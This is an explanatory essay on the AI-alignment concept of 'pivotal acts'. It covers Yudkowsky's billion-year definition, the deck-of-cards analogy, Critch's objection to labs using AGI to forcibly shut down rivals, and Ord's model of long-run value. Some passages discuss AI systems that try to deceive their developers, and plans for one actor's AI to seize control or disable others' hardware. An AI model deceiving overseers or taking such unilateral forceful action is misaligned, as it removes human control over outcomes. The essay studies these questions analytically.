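# Pivotal acts judged by their effects a billion years later

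## What a billion-year pivotal act is and where the idea comes from

A pivotal act is an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The term is used in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, who defined it in 2015 in *Pivotal act*, an entry he wrote for the online reference work Arbital. The definition is not limited to AI, so a treaty or a vaccine would qualify if enough of its effect survived. Anyone who claims that one of them qualifies has the same burden of proof as someone who makes the claim about an action involving AI.

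Yudkowsky's practical worry was about research money. If a funder who fears that advanced AI will wipe out humanity offers grants for "AI safety", applicants have a reason to propose papers they know they can finish, such as one on robotic cars putting truckers out of work. If somebody objects that unemployed truckers are not the end of the world, the applicant can reply that unemployment slows growth, that slower growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries will find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step may well be true, but Yudkowsky's complaint is that the chain runs through things like economic growth and friendliness between nations, which a great many other causes also affect, so the paper contributes very little to the final outcome. He called this a bait and switch because the applicant uses the importance of human survival to win funding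 for work that has little bearing on it.

This is why he labelled "pivotal act" a guarded term. The companion entry *guarded definition* defines a guarded term as one that somebody reserves for a narrow meaning because they expect pressure to stretch it. In the entry's example, Alice argues that because people are natural objects, shoppers choosing food in a supermarket are an instance of natural selection, so a programme in evolutionary biology ought to fund her paper on shopping. Bob and his colleagues start saying "ecologically natural selection" when they mean birds breeding in the wild. If Alice now insists that supermarkets are ecologically natural too, she commits what the entry calls an unusually strong discourtesy.

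In the discussion beneath a 2022 post on the term, one reader of the forum LessWrong objected that nobody can make stretching the term rude by decree, since rudeness needs wider social agreement. The same reader suspected that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage Arbital reports were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. Another reader proposed a duller name, "gigayear benefit", which nobody would be tempted to use loosely. The objection about rudeness is fair, but the narrow meaning is useful either way, because a person testing a claim can still hold the claimant to a large difference after a billion years.

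### Related terms, and the change of November 2021

The opposite of a pivotal act is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference a billion years later. It permanently destroys most of the future's potential value, as human extinction would. An astronomically significant event is any event that makes a large difference, good or bad, on that timescale.

Until November 2021, the term "pivotal" covered both good and bad events. The older text already mentioned a billion years, but it described events that will make "a large difference", so an AI that destroyed humanity counted as a pivotal event. This muddled discussions of strategy. Destroying the world looks far easier than saving it, so the answer to how hard pivotal acts tend to be depends heavily on whether ways of destroying it count. On 16 November 2021, a commenter who had complained about this edited the entry,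 after checking with Yudkowsky, to add the word "positive" and exclude disasters. The sentence that people now quote as the original definition is therefore a revision written six years after the term was introduced.

Arbital now describes pivotal acts as events that "upset the current gameboard", meaning they either secure a win or make one drastically more likely.

### The looser use

Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, recalls hearing the term only from 2020 onwards, and more often when MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. He thinks most people learned it from context without reading the entry. They picked up a meaning closer to the one in AISafety.info's *What are "pivotal acts"?*, which describes a unilateral action, carried out with powerful AI, that significantly reduces existential risk from AI, usually by delaying AI progress or limiting who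 can build dangerous systems. Johannes C. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*, complained that many people take the term to mean a dystopian plan to conquer the world with AI.

Yudkowsky himself helped spread the looser sense. *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes a pivotal act as a large task that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's or broader. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems. He offers it as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would need, and says he does not advocate it. He has in mind dangers that are six months or three years away.

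AISafety.info adds that Yudkowsky meant only acts that use powerful AI, which would exclude a human attack on an AI lab. The Arbital entry does not support this, since the first candidate on its list of potential pivotal acts is a large enhancement of human intelligence, which requires no AI.

The looser sense has produced its own dispute, mostly about force. Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argued that a lab which plans to shut down its rivals will frighten them into racing, whether or not it ever acts. In *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested that many states and companies could bring about the same outcome together. Otto Barten (2025), in *We should think about the pivotal act again*, thought that once the GPUs had been burned, only permanent suppression of humanity would stop people from making new ones. He proposed instead that a powerful AI should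 demonstrate what it can do, warn everyone and switch itself off.

The two senses differ on Barten's question, because an act can cut the risk from AI this decade and leave no trace in a million years. Raemon complained about people who say "pivotal act" when they mean something that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a way to turn the extra time into a lasting good outcome. For example, a six-year delay is enough if a second plan will succeed provided that humanity survives those six years. That seems right, but the delay then qualifies only because it leads to the long-run effect that the strict definition requires. From here on, "pivotal act" has the strict, billion-year sense, except where an argument plainly concerns the looser one.

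Another commenter on Raemon's post objected to the whole idea, arguing that the term puts an artificial break in a continuous range of actions and nudges people towards heroics. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding many layers of defence, and heroic rescues account for little of the safety. He then challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. Someone replied that AGI is new in the history of the world, so the lack of precedents is little evidence about it, and that a general rule about complex systems does not help anyone recognise an exception. History therefore cannot rule out pivotal acts, but the reply named no past case, which leaves a judge with nothing familiar to compare a new claim against.

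### Why a billion years

Arbital gives no derivation of the figure, which serves as a filter. Holden Karnofsky's *If I were a billion years old* helps show how the filter works by shrinking a billion years to the length of his own life, then 40 years. On this scale, humans began using tools about six weeks ago, farming began four hours ago, and the Industrial Revolution began a few minutes ago. An effect that lasts three centuries takes up about six minutes. To somebody that old, most current events would feel fleeting, but tools and industry would not.

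Effects that fade within centuries therefore don't count, however large they are while they last. Only effects that determine the long run do. This standard is harsh, and an act can be valuable without being pivotal. Averting a famine saves lives that matter as much as any others, but it doesn't count as pivotal here unless something permanent follows from it.

Such effects must be physically possible. The Sun brightens as it ages, and the extra heat will threaten life on Earth long before the Sun swells up and engulfs the planet about 5 billion years from now. Most modellers used to expect plants to die from lack of carbon dioxide before the heat killed them. Rocks weather faster in a warmer climate and draw carbon dioxide out of the air, and photosynthesis fails when too little is left. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*,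 list a dozen earlier estimates of how long land plants have left. Apart from a 1982 figure of 100 million years, these range from 500 million to 1.3 billion years. Their own model gives between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years if weathering responds only weakly to temperature, as recent data suggest. In that case carbon dioxide falls more slowly, and the plants die from heat instead.

In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) used a three-dimensional climate model instead of simpler ones, which overestimate the warming from a brighter Sun, and tested the extremes of strong and weak weathering. With strong weathering, carbon dioxide falls to 10 parts per million, the usual starvation limit for plants, after 1.35 billion years. If some plants can survive on a tenth of that, vegetation lasts 1.84 billion years. With weak weathering, the planet becomes too hot for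 all land plants after 1.87 billion years. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) finds that a future lifespan of more than about a billion years is very likely, but when volcanic outgassing varies randomly, it says only that the chance of a shorter one is "below 50%".

The usual estimate of 500 million to a billion more habitable years thus looks too low, at least for plants. Animals may have less time than plants. In *The future lifespan of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, Ozaki and Reinhard (2021) estimated that the air will stay rich in oxygen for another 1.08 billion years, plus or minus 0.14 billion. In their model, oxygen falls partly because plants run short of carbon dioxide, so if plants survive longer, the oxygen presumably will too.

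On these numbers, the biosphere would naturally last a billion years, but not much longer. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) describes planetary-scale engineering that a capable civilisation could use to keep the Earth habitable after the Sun's habitable zone has moved past it. Adams and Laughlin (1996), in *A Dying Universe*, calculate that the smallest stars burn for about 10<sup>13</sup> years, ten thousand times longer than a billion years, and they place the whole course of ordinary stellar evolution between 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> years. A civilisation that can live by the light of other stars would therefore have nearly all of its history still ahead of it at the billion-year mark. Temporary effects will have ended by then, but any difference that remains could still have most of its consequences to come.

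### Expected value, the default future and longtermism

Nobody can be certain what an act will do over a billion years, so arguments about it usually use expected value. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. To use invented numbers, a one-in-a-million chance of securing a future with a quadrillion lives has an expected value of a billion lives.

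Any such calculation compares the future with the act to the default future, which is what would have happened without it. Only the difference counts as the act's effect. If someone else would have done the same thing a year later, the act may only have made it happen a year sooner.

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of the present. Its main arguments are older than the Arbital entry. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) names the philosophers Nick Bostrom, for papers of 2003 and 2013, and Nick Beckstead, for work of 2013, among its proponents. Bostrom built his case around existential risk, which in the summary of *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) is any risk that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to restrict its potential permanently and drastically. If humanity survives, the number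 of people who could yet live is astronomically large, so even a small cut in the probability of such a disaster has enormous expected value. (His 2003 paper weighs this against the cost of delay in reaching a large future, a matter for the measurement of value.)

Beckstead's central argument starts from two premises. The first is that "Humanity may survive for millions, billions, or trillions of years". The second is that if this is true, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. The first premise requires only a real chance of a long future, but the second is stronger. As *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* points out, the astronomical scale most plausibly comes from the number of individuals who might exist, so a reader who doubts that value keeps growing with numbers has a reason to question the second premise. Neither premise shows that anyone alive now can change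 how the future goes, which a claim about a pivotal act must also establish.

The definition of a pivotal act takes its stakes from this tradition but restricts which acts count. When a quadrillion lives are at stake, almost anyone can claim a large expected value for their project by citing a tiny probability that it will help, as the grant applicant with the truckers does. Yudkowsky answered that a non-zero impact on astronomical stakes is different from a game-changing one. He granted that people wouldn't need this qualitative distinction if they could reliably quantify each act's contribution, but he thought they probably couldn't.

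A person can use the definition without being a longtermist. Whether an act will make a large difference in a billion years is a separate question from how much that difference should weigh against poverty or disease today. In practice, though, the answers affect each other. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about the arguments for that risk make nearer-term causes relatively more attractive.

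### The questions a judge has to answer

Anyone assessing a claim that an act is pivotal can take these questions in order, because most of them depend on earlier answers.

1. Does the act meet the definition, or does it only add a little to a pool that has many other inputs? Arbital's comparison with dealing a deck of cards helps here.
2. How large is the difference between the future with the act and the default future, and in what units?
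3. How long will the difference last?
4. What would hold it in place? One candidate is lock-in, a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some important feature of the long-run future will turn out.
5. Would the same result have come about anyway, perhaps later or by other hands?
6. Is the effect good? A difference can be very large and very durable and still be for the worse, and the person who proposes the act may have no adequate grounds for saying which it is.
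7. What counts as success, and when could anyone know? Nobody can wait for the billionth year, so the judge needs some earlier sign and a reason to trust it.

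## Testing whether a proposed act meets the definition

The definition concerns a year that nobody alive will see, so a judge has to work from signs that appear sooner. Yudkowsky supplies some in the Arbital entry, mostly through examples. Put as questions, they are:

1. Does the act settle how the long run goes, or at least sharply change the odds?
2. Is the best strategy after the act different from the best strategy before it?
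3. Is the act the main cause of the improvement, or does it add to a large pool that many other things also feed?

The question about odds is closest to the definition. The questions about strategy and the pool are useful because people rarely know the odds but can often tell whether everyone would have to change plans, or whether a great many other causes push in the same direction.

The answers can conflict, and Yudkowsky never explains what to do when they do, since they agree in his examples. If a government moved AI regulation from one ministry to another, everybody who lobbied the old ministry would need a new strategy, but the odds of a good long-run future might not change. A change of strategy is weak evidence that an act is pivotal unless it comes from a change in what Yudkowsky calls "the major determinants of winning".

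### Yudkowsky's own cases

The grant applicant's study of unemployed truckers fails the test because its effect is diluted in a large pool of other causes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the study cuts truckers' unemployment by 1%, that this unemployment accounts for 1% of the change in world growth, that growth accounts for a tenth of how well countries get along, and that getting along well raises the chance of avoiding an arms race by ten percentage points. The study then improves that chance by one in a million.

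The applicant can still insist that one in a million is worth having when the whole future is at stake. But Yudkowsky wants to know where the largest and easiest gains are. A funder who could choose among thousands of such projects learns very little from hearing that this one is relevant.

He holds disasters to the same standard. In one of his examples, robotic cars all malfunction at once and run over pedestrians. People bury their dead and carry on, and he doesn't count the event as an existential catastrophe, even if it somewhat influences how AI develops.

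The theorem-proving oracle is a harder case because it sounds more relevant. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions. Yudkowsky takes the example from a dialogue in which two characters try to confine an oracle they don't trust. Each time they think of a way its answers could do harm, they add a restriction, until it can only output proofs of theorems that people chose in advance, written in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms behind most of mathematics. A machine checks each proof and then discards it. People outside learn only whether the oracle proved each theorem, so a thousand theorems give them at most a thousand bits of information.

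Such a device might greatly advance mathematics, which is useful in alignment research. But mathematical progress has many other inputs, and nobody has named a theorem that would save the world if people knew it was provable. Starting the oracle would not immediately change the state of the alignment problem. Yudkowsky's verdict covers only the uses people have thought of so far. He writes that if a reader thought of a clever use for the oracle that opened a direct path to safety, MIRI would make it a high-priority line of research.

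He lists proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, among events that are not astronomically significant, along with curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market. A proof does nothing to solve the alignment problem. An AI able to find such a proof might matter a great deal, but then the event to test is the building of that AI, and the proof is only evidence of what the AI can do.

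Uploading fifty researchers and running them at high speed meets the definition of a pivotal act. In this example, the operators of a limited AI, which Yudkowsky calls a genie because it carries out orders, have barred it from modelling human minds in much detail, but it can still design molecular machines. They tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software with as little error as possible, and then they run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher gets 10,000 years to think per calendar year, so the group gets half a million researcher-years. Hiring 500,000 ordinary researchers for a year would provide the same total, but none of them could spend a century following up one idea.

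Yudkowsky counts the act as pivotal even though the uploads still have to solve the alignment problem and might fail. It gives the fifty practically unlimited time, whereas otherwise they would be racing the rest of the world at equal speed, with little time to check their work. They are also the only uploads, and by default there would have been none, so their effect is not diluted by that of many others. He thinks the extra time alone could plausibly make the difference between an AI that achieves about 100% of the possible value and one that achieves about 0%.

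That verdict depends on thinking time being the researchers' main constraint. If they need the result of an experiment that takes a month in the outside world, they must wait 833 years of their own time. The speed would therefore help much less with problems that require experiments than with those that can be solved by thought alone. The figures of 100% and 0% also depend on the future turning out either very well or very badly, with little in between.

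The example of the fifty researchers also loosens the definition a little. A pivotal act *will* make a large difference after a billion years, but researchers who fail may make none. If the act counts whether or not they succeed, a judge is assessing its odds of making that difference at the time of the act, not the eventual result. The term seems hard to apply any other way, because the result won't be known for a billion years. An act can therefore be judged pivotal and still make no difference.

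### Borderline cases and safe but useless machines

Three items on Arbital about raising human intelligence give a better idea of where Yudkowsky puts the line:

- He rejects an extremely expensive method that adds the equivalent of 5 IQ points and doesn't work reliably on people who are already very smart.
- He calls widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to at least the equivalent of IQ 120 borderline.
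- He lists enhancement that makes the best enhanced people qualitatively smarter than the smartest people now alive as a potential pivotal act.

The gene therapy would raise the IQ of the most people, since about 91% score below 120 on the usual scale. Yudkowsky presumably ranks it lower because he expects a few exceptional people to solve the problems that decide the long run, and the therapy wouldn't directly help them. Someone who thinks the long run depends more on the good sense of voters and officials could reasonably rank the two the other way round. The tests don't settle the ranking, because applying them requires already having a view about what decides the outcome.

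His other borderline case is a single world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies. He gives no reason for the doubt, but he might hesitate because such a government could last for ages or collapse in a century, and could use its powers badly.

The tests help people who design AI notice when a safe design isn't pivotal. Yudkowsky points out that it is trivial to make an "AI" that is perfectly safe but can't do anything pivotal, such as Google Maps or a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. He wants a pivotal act narrow enough that an AI which did only that would be much safer to build. This is hard to find, because most interesting tasks need general abilities and most interesting goals can need very complicated value judgements before an AI can pursue them safely. The theorem-proving oracle came from the same search and errs towards safety. If its designers could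 pass it off as pivotal because mathematics is relevant to everything, they would appear to have found what Yudkowsky is looking for, but the world would be in as much danger as before.

### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky argues that building voice assistants does nothing to stop anyone from building general AI later. Researchers, he says, will keep producing systems, some for chess and some for the stock market, and more powerful ones will follow. He uses his comparison with a deck of cards to answer the argument that companies will build voice assistants because most consumers want them and have no use for general AI.

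The comparison likens research to dealing cards from a deck until the first ace appears. The aces are superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than any human. A red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a disastrous one.

Suppose the deck has 1,000 cards, including ten aces, only one of which is red. After a fair shuffle, each ace is equally likely to turn up first, so the chance of a good ending, a red first ace, is 10%. On average, the first ace is the 91st card. Adding 500 non-aces, which could represent 500 new voice assistants, moves that average to about the 136th card. The wait is about 50% longer, but the chance that the first ace is red is still 10%. Dealing 1% faster or slower, or changing the colours of the non-aces, doesn't affect that chance either. Arbital classes all such changes as not astronomically significant.

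A card that replaces eight of the nine black aces with red ones raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90%. Yudkowsky counts this card as pivotal, although the game goes on and nobody has won yet. The card represents what he hopes the uploaded researchers would achieve. But he calls a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% "highly desirable, but not pivotal".

There is also a Joker, which permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace. He describes it as definitely significant but not necessarily good. Its value depends on how many of the aces are red. Suppose a red ace scores 100, a black ace scores 0, and a world that never gets a superintelligence scores 40. If one ace in ten is red, playing on scores 10 on average, so the Joker gains 30 points. If nine in ten are red, playing on scores 90 on average, so the Joker loses 50. Anyone who calls a permanent halt to AI a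 pivotal act therefore has to show how likely superintelligence was to turn out well without the halt.

The comparison assumes that nobody changes the aces during the deal, so the speed of dealing makes no difference. A judge should be wary of this assumption, because if people are turning black aces red, slower dealing gives them time to turn more.

### Eighty small cards

On the same scoring, the pivotal card, which takes the red share from 10% to 90%, adds 80 points to the expected result, and the card that takes it from 50% to 51% adds one. But eighty one-point cards played one after another also take the deck from 10% to 90%, even though each of them fails Yudkowsky's test. His line therefore marks a difference in kind and does not follow from expected value. Even one point is a large amount if a quadrillion lives depend on the outcome, because it is then worth ten trillion lives in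 expectation.

Yudkowsky does not explain where between one and eighty percentage points an increase becomes drastic, or whether to measure it in points or as a ratio. A card that raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1.1% adds one percentage point but makes success eleven times as likely. Someone who thinks the world is nearly doomed might well call that drastic, while someone who cares about expected value would count it as a one-point gain.

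He draws the line anyway because he doubts that anyone can put reliable numbers on such acts. This doubt matters more for small claims than for large ones. If estimates of an act's effect typically miss by about five points in either direction, an estimated gain of one point could easily be a loss of four, while an estimated gain of eighty is almost certainly a large gain. The problem gets worse when many people compete for money. If a thousand projects have no effect at all, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of five points, the best-looking project will seem to add about sixteen, and a funder who picks it is rewarding luck. This is a good reason to set the bar well above the typical error, though it assumes that errors don't grow with the size of the claim, and someone who is wrong about what an upload could do may be wrong by eighty points.

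Applicants also choose which projects to propose. Yudkowsky explains on Arbital that once applicants can justify a project by appealing to something as broad as friendliness between nations, so many projects are eligible that they include papers people find attractive for ordinary reasons. Such papers unnerve nobody, and the author knows how to write them. Academics would write them anyway, so funding them changes little.

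Yudkowsky thinks better options tend to be neglected because something puts people off. His example is the problem of describing an AI that can rewrite itself and whose goals provably stay the same. A researcher who takes it on may get nowhere, which is frightening, while a paper on robotic cars is sure to succeed. He accepts that the problem may be too hard, but argues that even then the paper on cars would be worth funding only if no neglected and workable project contributed more.

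That reply is sound, but it doesn't show that a pivotal project exists, and he himself makes the point conditionally. If no such project is available, a funder who turns down everything else will achieve nothing, even though eighty one-point improvements were on offer. The distinction seems safer as advice about where to look first than as a reason to reject an act backed by good evidence.

### Whether the world has such a line in it

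Some critics think the distinction misdescribes how the world gets safer. In the discussion under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the commenter who brought up the many layers of defence in a nuclear power plant also called the concept a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. Thinking up a single act that would end the danger from AI is a tidier problem than reducing the risk, but the commenter thinks it is harder.

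Rob Bensinger, who defended the concept, thought that describing a concrete sequence of events makes the difficulty easier to see rather than adding to it, and that people who keep their plans vague feel hopeful because they have never had to face the trade-offs. In his view, AGI destroys the world by default, and no smooth process leads from 2022 to a wonderful future without somebody deliberately taking major actions along the way.

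The critic agreed that extrapolating the current path ends in catastrophe, and that heroic interventions sometimes work. But he expected that as AI systems grow more powerful, developers would want alignment for their own reasons, because aligned systems perform better and the theory behind them helps to build competitive products. He did not claim that this incentive would be enough, though he thought forces like it could become strong enough without any event that people would recognise as important at the time.

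Research on accidents gives his general point some support. Cook (1998), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, argues that transport, healthcare and power generation are inherently hazardous. People can sometimes change how often they are exposed to the hazards, but they can't remove them. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, reports that a holistic approach, which treats safety as a property of the whole system, has significantly decreased accident rates in many industries, particularly aviation. But airlines have had many accidents to learn from, and there were still engineers to investigate each one. The two sides disagree about whether AI will give people the same chance, so aviation's record can't settle the dispute.

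*Continuity Assumptions*, a LessWrong post from 2022, traces this and many other disputes about AI to a difference in intuition. Some people expect AI to jump from systems too weak to help to systems strong enough to kill everyone. Others expect progress that may be very fast but still passes through intermediate systems. If progress is continuous in this way, some systems will try to deceive people and be bad at it. Developers who test for deception throughout training could notice such a system and stop, and they would get more than one try at alignment. The post does not treat this as a guarantee of safety, since humans could still end up powerless even if developers aligned each individual system almost perfectly.

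Readers of that post raised good objections. One imagined an AI that goes from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours, which is continuous progress but too fast for anyone who needs a week to react. The post's author answered that developers with proper oversight could still halt the training, perhaps because an earlier, smaller disaster had made them careful. Another reader noted that the order of events matters as much as their smoothness, because even with gradual progress, AI could become able to kill everyone before it becomes able to help prevent that.

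The same reader listed the threats that defenders would have to block, among them engineered plagues, nuclear war and attacks on power grids, and thought it unlikely that they would succeed on every front. Defenses against separate threats differ from the layers in a power plant, where any one layer can stop an accident. If ten such layers each fail half the time, independently, they all fail together about once in a thousand times. With separate fronts, a breach in any one may be fatal. If ten fronts each hold with a probability of 95%, independently, the chance that all of them hold is only 60%. Layered measures are therefore much stronger when they all guard against the same danger than when each guards against a different one. Independence is also doubtful if the danger is a clever opponent, who may find one trick that defeats every layer.

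Another comment points out that a system can change smoothly over time, yet a small change in where it starts can cause a large jump in its long-run outcome. For example, if a quantity *x* changes at the rate *x* − *x*³, it approaches 1 when it starts at 0.01 and −1 when it starts at −0.01. Similarly, a tiny difference in where a ball starts near the top of a ridge can decide which valley it rolls into.

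So an act can be pivotal without causing a sudden break in events, as long as it changes where they end up. The ridge also helps explain the one-point card. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be anywhere within 50 metres of the ridge line on either side, and somebody pushes it one metre to the right. The chance that it ends up in the right-hand valley rises from 50% to 51%. The push changes which valley the ball reaches in one case out of a hundred and makes no difference in the rest. In that one case, a historian who knew where the ball had started might rightly call the push pivotal. A judge who has to decide beforehand cannot know whether this is that case, and can only call the push highly desirable.

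### Critch's alternative: many actors

Andrew Critch agrees that humanity needs a large change of direction, but he objects to trying to get the whole change from a single person, institution or AI system. In 2022, he wrote that he had heard the same argument from dozens of people. They argued that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to shut the others down by force.

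Critch accepts the premises, except that he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". With that change, the conclusion no longer follows. A group with such powerful technology could demonstrate it to influential outsiders who had not believed it possible, and those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. Critch thinks humanity should have the means to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan the shutdown.

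His other argument is that the plan does harm before anyone carries it out. A lab that means to use force against its rivals will need staff who tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. They will find it hard to collaborate with other institutions, and as the lab grows they will start to distrust each other. Once they have a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it quickly. Meanwhile, the rivals will hear about the plan, including from people who leave the lab, and will speed up their own work.

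*Claim*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models this worry as a game in which two equally capable developers each decide whether to pursue AI aggressively. It assumes that whoever builds a friendly AI can immediately control all other AI development. The author used software for the algebra and did not check it carefully, so a simpler version with invented numbers may be more useful.

In this version, a lab scores 100 if it builds the first safe AGI and 0 in a catastrophe. If the rival builds it first, the lab scores 90 when the rival would leave it alone and 40 when the rival would shut it down by force. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither lab races, 20% if one does and 30% if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a racing lab beats a cautious one 80% of the time, and if both labs race or neither does, each wins half the time. The lab's average scores are as follows.

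| | Rival would leave it alone | Rival would shut it down |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab races | 85.5 | 63.0 |
| Only this lab races | 78.4 | 70.4 |
| Only the rival races | 73.6 | 41.6 |
| Both labs race | 66.5 | 49.0 |

When neither lab threatens the other, each does better by being cautious whatever its rival does, but when both make threats, racing is the better choice in either case. Both labs then race, so each gets 49 points instead of the 63 it could have had, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 30% before anyone has shut anything down. A judge should weigh those 20 percentage points against what the act is supposed to gain. Less risk should count against the act if the labs would have raced anyway, for money or prestige, because the threats then add little to it.

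Critch proposes aiming for a "pivotal outcome" instead, through a "pivotal process" with many participants. His example is an immune system against runaway AI, with a much more secure internet and a network of devices that could disable equipment running such an AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed a part. He thinks the shared version is safer because the world changes piece by piece, and easier because the participants don't alarm everybody else. He admits that the coordination would be very difficult.

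Such a process is hard to judge by Yudkowsky's tests. The finished system might change the odds sharply and call for new strategies, yet each company's share could look like one input among many, so the question about the pool would rule out every part of a success. It therefore makes sense to test the process as a whole, but then the applicant with the truckers can say that his paper belongs to a process too. A comment under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* suggests how to exclude him. The commenter wrote that many vague plans sound helpful but, even combined, are not enough to leave the period of acute danger. The critic of pivotal acts agreed that it is worth asking what safe end a plan implies. Unlike the applicant, the builders of Critch's immune system can describe the state they are working towards and the part each of them supplies.

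Yudkowsky was not persuaded by the illustration. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He said he had chosen his own frightening example in order to be frank, and that Critch's sounded milder only because it was vague. This criticism is fair. If the rules must hold everywhere, somebody has to enforce them against the unwilling. Dividing that work among many institutions doesn't remove the coercion, though it may make it more legitimate and less alarming, which was much of Critch's point.

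Other readers worried that a plan with many steps and participants has more ways to fail, and that its complexity makes flaws harder to spot. One of them added that procedural delays would slow careful projects most, and that these are the projects people should least want to slow once AGI is close. He also asked Critch not to make the subject shameful to discuss, since even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want people to have thought about it in advance. He argued that such an act need not attack anyone's property, because running fast copies of the best human thinkers might be enough.

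One reader gave a more practical reply, arguing that people consider acting alone mainly because they have given up on persuading governments. Critch can recommend that outsiders regulate AI, but "humanity should do X" is not yet a plan, and if persuasion is hopeless, the process he prefers is not available. The view that persuasion is hopeless was a judgement about politics in 2022, and a reader today would have to reassess it.

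A critic complained that the definition stops people from considering a measure with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If that means a fifth of those not yet convinced, and the measure works, it wins over 67% of developers in five years and 89% in ten. An observer who checked each year's gain separately against the tests might reject all of them. The measure could pass if assessed over the decade, provided that developers' beliefs decide how the long run goes.

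Otto Barten raised a similar doubt about acts aimed at machines in 2025, when he criticized earlier proposals because he thought they paid too much attention to hardware and too little to people and power structures. Destroying equipment may quickly change everyone's strategy and so look pivotal, but people who can rebuild it will return to their earlier strategies.

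## Measuring the difference between two long futures

A treaty that makes catastrophe slightly less likely and a discovery that brings every later discovery forward by a year may both improve the long run, but in different ways. Comparing them requires a common unit. The philosopher Toby Ord gets one in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* by drawing the future as a curve.

Humanity's trajectory is a curve, *v*(*t*), whose height at time *t* is the value of humanity at that moment, in units of value per year. Today is time 0, and the curve stops at τ, when humanity ends. The area under the curve is *V*, the total value of the future, which equals the average height, *v*<sub>avg</sub>, times τ. An act replaces this curve with another, and the value of the act is the new area minus the old.

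Suppose a future lasts a billion years, so τ = 10<sup>9</sup>. Its value per year is 1 today, rises linearly to 100 over the next ten thousand years, and stays there. The average is then very nearly 100 per year, and the whole future is worth about 10<sup>11</sup> units, of which the coming century contributes about 150.

### What the method assumes

Adding up areas makes sense only on some ethical views. It must be possible to measure value at least roughly and to sum it, and every bit of value must belong to a date. The total view in population ethics, which adds up everybody's wellbeing, meets both conditions. So does a view on which extra people alive at the same time add less and less value. But Ord has to exclude the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, because the worth of a happy life in the year 5000 would then depend on how happy everybody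 else in history was. He also excludes the view that each new life adds less value the more people have already lived. Someone who thinks a history of improvement is better than a history of decline can't use the method either, since reversing the curve leaves the area unchanged.

The curve doesn't account for rights or unbreakable rules. A judge has to weigh these separately, even for a coup that increased the area under the curve.

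Ord doesn't discount value just because it comes later. He accepts discounting future money, because people can invest money they have now and because extra money does less for them as they get richer, but neither is a reason to discount wellbeing itself. The chance that humanity will die out first is a good reason to count distant benefits for less, and he would include it in the probability of each trajectory.

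The choice of discount rate largely determines the result of a comparison over a billion years. At 1% a year, the whole future in the example is worth less than 10,000 units, and everything after the first thousand years contributes less than one unit. Anyone who discounts at that rate has no reason to care whether an act is pivotal.

### Five ways to change the curve

An **advancement** shifts the curve to the left by a short time δ*t*. Ord means that all kinds of progress, moral and political as well as technical, happen earlier by the same amount. He thinks gaining a full year might take as much effort as everyone alive puts in over a year, so a gain of days is more realistic.

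Suppose the end date τ doesn't move, perhaps because an asteroid sets it. Call the area under the first δ*t* years of the old curve A, and the area under the rest of it B. The old future is worth A + B. The new one skips A and completes B δ*t* years before τ. Those remaining years are worth C, the area under the δ*t* years that would have come next on the old curve if humanity had survived past τ. The new future is therefore worth B + C, and the advancement adds C − A.

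The curve is nearly flat over so short a time, so C is roughly a thin rectangle whose height is the final value, *v*<sub>τ</sub>, and A is roughly one whose height is today's value, *v*<sub>0</sub>. The advancement therefore adds about (*v*<sub>τ</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>)δ*t*. In the example, advancing by one year adds 100 − 1 = 99 units. B cancels out, so the result would be the same if the plateau lasted a thousand times as long.

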